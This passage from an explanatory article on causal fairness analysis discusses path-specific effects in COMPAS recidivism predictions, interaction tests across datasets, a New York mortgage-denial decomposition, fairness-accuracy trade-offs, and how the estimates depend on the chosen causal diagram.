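Northpointe's predictions violate the ruling on both the direct and the indirect effect. Allowing the direct path would probably not help, because the direct effect on the predictions would then have to match the direct effect on reoffending, which is about zero. The spurious effect on the predictions complies with the ruling because it doesn't differ significantly from the spurious effect on reoffending.

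The adjusted predictions pass all three tests, but passing doesn't prove that an effect is zero. The interval for the indirect effect on these predictions extends to 2.2 points, which is more than 40% of the indirect effect on reoffending.

The direct effect of race on reoffending is close to zero here. In the unconstrained network of Edström and colleagues, switching a person's race changes their predicted log-odds of reoffending by 0.29 on average, or about 7 percentage points at a risk of 50%. Both results can hold because opposite effects cancel in the first measure but not in the second, which also counts estimation error as influence. The studies also define the racial groups differently, and only Plečko and Bareinboim include juvenile offences. The 0.29 therefore describes the fitted network and isn't evidence that race directly affects reoffending. If race has so little direct effect,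 most of the accuracy lost in tuning probably comes from removing age and sex.

Plečko and Bareinboim varied the list of allowed effects and found that allowing more of them generally made the score more accurate and widened the gap between groups. Allowing the path through the criminal record accounted for most of this change, while allowing the spurious effect of age and sex changed little.

The second dataset, on US government employees in 2018, shows a different pattern. The outcome is whether a person earns more than the median of $42,000 a year. Being a man has a large direct effect on this outcome, and an unconstrained forecast reproduces that effect. The unconstrained forecast comes close to ordinary predictive parity but leaves a large gap between women and men. The adjusted forecast has a small gap but is further from predictive parity.

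### How often do interactions occur?

Whether a fair predictor exists on real data depends on whether allowed and disallowed variables interact. Plečko provides some evidence on this from 50 tests on ten public datasets. Ten of the tests were significant before correction for multiple testing, compared with the two or three expected by chance if there were no interactions.

| Interacting effects | Datasets with a significant result |
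|---|---|
| Direct and indirect | Census 2018, HELOC, Adult, Obesity |
| Total and spurious | Census 2018, MIMIC-IV, HELOC, Wine Quality |
| Direct and spurious | HELOC |
| Indirect and spurious | MIMIC-IV |
| Direct, indirect and spurious | None |

HELOC contains applications for home-equity credit, and MIMIC-IV contains records of intensive-care patients. The tests detected no interaction of any type in the COMPAS, credit-card default, bank marketing or diabetes datasets.

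Interactions between direct and indirect effects matter most for a score that must drop the direct effect of an attribute and keep its effect through a mediator. Plečko found them in four datasets, but in three of these the attribute isn't one that anti-discrimination law would normally protect: late payments in HELOC, education in Adult and a family history of overweight in Obesity. Race or sex is the attribute in only four of the ten datasets, and of those only Census 2018 shows a direct-indirect interaction. Four datasets are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

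Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale, which Plečko's table of results doesn't name. It is probably the difference scale, since an appendix describes that as the main text's focus. Finding no interaction on that scale is little evidence of whether there is one in the log-odds, which Edström and colleagues tuned.

Race may have interactions in the COMPAS data despite the lack of significant results. The dataset has 7,214 people, and in Plečko's simulations the tests missed some real interactions even with 8,000 observations. The tuning results provide some separate evidence that interactions are weak, because strong interactions between the protected attributes and the criminal record would have made it hard to reduce both losses to about 0.05. But this evidence concerns the fitted network, which may have missed interactions in the real outcome.

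### A mortgage gap divided among mediators

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) studies 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 9.5% of white applicants and 17.0% of Black applicants. Using a subsample of 30,000 applications, the study estimates a gap of 7.9 percentage points, slightly more than the raw difference of 7.5. It attributes 1.9 points to the direct effect of race, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.6, and 6.1 points to applicants' finances. If lenders removed the direct effect and kept the financial criteria, about three quarters of the gap would remain. A score with predictive parity along the financial paths would have to reproduce this remaining gap.

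Rajamanickam then divides the 6.1 points among four mediators: 2.4 for debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 for credit score, 1.4 for income and 0.7 for loan size relative to property value. For each mediator, the method multiplies the coefficient for race's effect on the mediator by the coefficient for the mediator's effect on denial.

This method uses the same second coefficient for everybody, so it assumes that a higher debt ratio raises the chance of denial equally for Black and white applicants. That is also the condition for a fair predictor to exist. Suppose instead that each extra point of debt ratio raised the denial rate by 0.5 points for white applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants. Black applicants' debt ratios are 2.9 points higher on average, so the effect through debt would be 1.5 points with the slope for white applicants and 2.3 with the slope for Black applicants. A single slope fitted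 to all applicants would be close to 0.5, because 92% of them are white.

Readers cannot detect such a discrepancy from the published parts, because the study rescales them to add up to the indirect total. That total is defined with race held at Black while the finances change, so it includes any interaction between race and finances.

Multiplying coefficients also ignores the influence of one mediator on another. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* proves that the order of the mediators doesn't change how the effect is divided among them if the model is linear and the mediators are independent given the protected attribute and the shared causes. Income and the debt-to-income ratio can hardly be independent, because income is the ratio's denominator.

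The figure for credit scores also relies on inferred scores, because the mortgage data contain none. Rajamanickam infers them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for denial for rejected applications. The mediator therefore depends partly on the outcome it is supposed to explain. Rajamanickam treats this as ordinary measurement error that makes the indirect effect look too small, but an error that depends on the decision could distort the estimate in either direction.

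### Is a causally fair policy a bad bargain?

Designers may accept a loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness, so the loss isn't an objection by itself. But Nilforoshan and colleagues argued in 2022 that it is usually unnecessary. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, by Plečko and Bareinboim, summarises their result as showing that for almost any decision policy that satisfies a causal fairness constraint, a second policy has the same gap between groups and higher utility. In college admissions, for example, people who value both academic preparation and diversity would prefer the second policy.

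The hiring model can illustrate the objection if its percentages stand for the chance of doing the job well. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 40 jobs, and the employer disallows both the direct effect of gender and its effect through the doctorate. With no other information, the employer has to give everybody the same score and draw lots. On average, it hires 20 women, of whom 7 do well, and 20 men, of whom 10 do well. If it instead chose 20 women and 20 men who all had doctorates, 12 women and 13 men would do well. It would hire the same numbers of women and men, but 25 employees would do well instead of 17.

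The objection is weaker when the doctorate is an allowed mediator. The fair score is then 60% for applicants with a doctorate and 10% for those without, so the employer chooses at random from the 120 applicants who have one. No policy that hires the same numbers of women and men can do better, because everyone hired already comes from the best-qualified part of their group.

This holds whenever a fair predictor exists and every input except the protected attribute is allowed. Within each group, the fair score differs from the best forecast only by a constant, so both rank people in the same order. A policy that hires different numbers from each group could still be better on both counts if the direct effect the designers removed had favoured the group they want to hire more of.

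Refitting without the attribute loses this advantage. In the linear model, the score 0.8Z + 0.4W ranks people with the same X differently from the best forecast, which weights Z and W equally. Designers could therefore choose better candidates from each group without changing how many they choose. Dropping a mediator or replacing it with a generated one also changes the ranking within groups.

Anyone who disallows the path through prior offences can also question how the objection measures utility. If biased policing affects both past arrests and the new arrests that count as reoffending, a policy that predicts new arrests better isn't necessarily a better policy. The objection is stronger for outcomes whose value everyone agrees on, such as doing a job well.

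### Accuracy lost path by path

Plečko and Bareinboim ask how much accuracy each constraint costs. They start from a score without constraints, remove one effect at a time and record how much the prediction error rises. Their main example is a linear model in which X is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

W = βX + U_W

Y = αX + γW + U_Y

If each score may include the best constant, removing the direct effect raises the mean squared error by

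α²/4

Removing the indirect effect as well adds

(β²γ² + 2αβγ)/4 + γ²σ_W²

where σ_W² is the variance of U_W. The published formulas differ because their scores contain no constant and the term in αβγ is half as large as it should be.

Suppose all three coefficients and the variance of U_W are 1. The gap between the groups is 2, and removing either effect reduces it by 1. Removing the direct effect first raises the mean squared error by 0.25, and then removing the indirect effect raises it by another 1.75. Discarding U_W accounts for 1 of that 1.75, which designers could avoid by correcting each person's W for X.

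The loss added by removing each effect also depends on the order. Removing the indirect effect first adds 1.25, and then removing the direct effect adds 0.75. Plečko and Bareinboim show that their method of dividing the total is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over all possible orders. In the example, this assigns 0.5 to the direct effect and 1.5 to the indirect effect.

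They also compare the constraints by dividing the change in the gap by the added error. This ratio is useful if the aim is to narrow the gap, but a designer who considers the direct effect wrong in itself would remove it even if that widened the gap.

Across several real datasets, Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and utility are almost always in tension. Some earlier studies found little or no trade-off, but they often used other criteria, such as equal error rates, which a perfect predictor meets automatically. A loss of accuracy can also influence which paths are allowed. Plečko and Bareinboim note that in some European Court of Justice rulings, a large enough loss has helped justify a claim of business necessity.

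### The assumptions behind the estimates

Each of these estimates depends on a causal diagram that the analyst must supply. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* shows how much the estimates can change with the diagram. It reports a direct effect of gender of about 16 points in the Adult data when the diagram has education as a shared cause and working hours as a mediator. When the diagram instead has family relationship and native country as shared causes, and hours and occupation as mediators, the direct effect is about half a point in the opposite direction, and nearly the whole 17-point gap is spurious.

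The second diagram is hard to defend because it assumes that gender doesn't influence the relationship variable, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The first diagram is open to a similar objection, because gender may influence education. An auditor could find strong direct discrimination or none, depending on which diagram they accept.

The same problem arises with neighbourhoods in the mortgage study. Rajamanickam treats the characteristics of an applicant's census tract as unaffected by race. But Black applicants live in tracts where the minority share of the population is 30.5 percentage points higher, partly because of past segregation. Rajamanickam acknowledges that if the tract is a mediator, some of the direct effect becomes indirect.

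The analyst must also assume that no unrecorded factor distorts the estimated effects. In the COMPAS study, Plečko and Bareinboim assume no hidden shared causes beyond those their diagram allows. They mention that one can relax this assumption by calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single value.

Rajamanickam claims to need weaker assumptions, and says that unrecorded factors such as neighbourhood disinvestment may influence both finances and denials. The proof doesn't support this claim, because it equates the denial rate that would result from giving people certain finances with the rate among people who already have them. The two rates can differ if a hidden factor affects both finances and denials, so the 1.9 points are not a secure lower bound on direct discrimination. The study also calculates that a hidden factor could explain away the direct effect if it were associated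 with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68, which is below the study's own standard for a robust result, a ratio well above 2.

Even with a correct diagram and perfect estimates, someone must still decide which paths to allow. Suppose we take the effects on reoffending in the COMPAS data at face value, and a court disallows the direct effect of race. If the court allows both the path through the criminal record and the differences due to age and sex, a compliant score must have a gap of about 8 points between white and non-white people. The gap must be 5 points if the court allows only the path through the record, 3 if it allows only age and sex, and zero if it allows neither.
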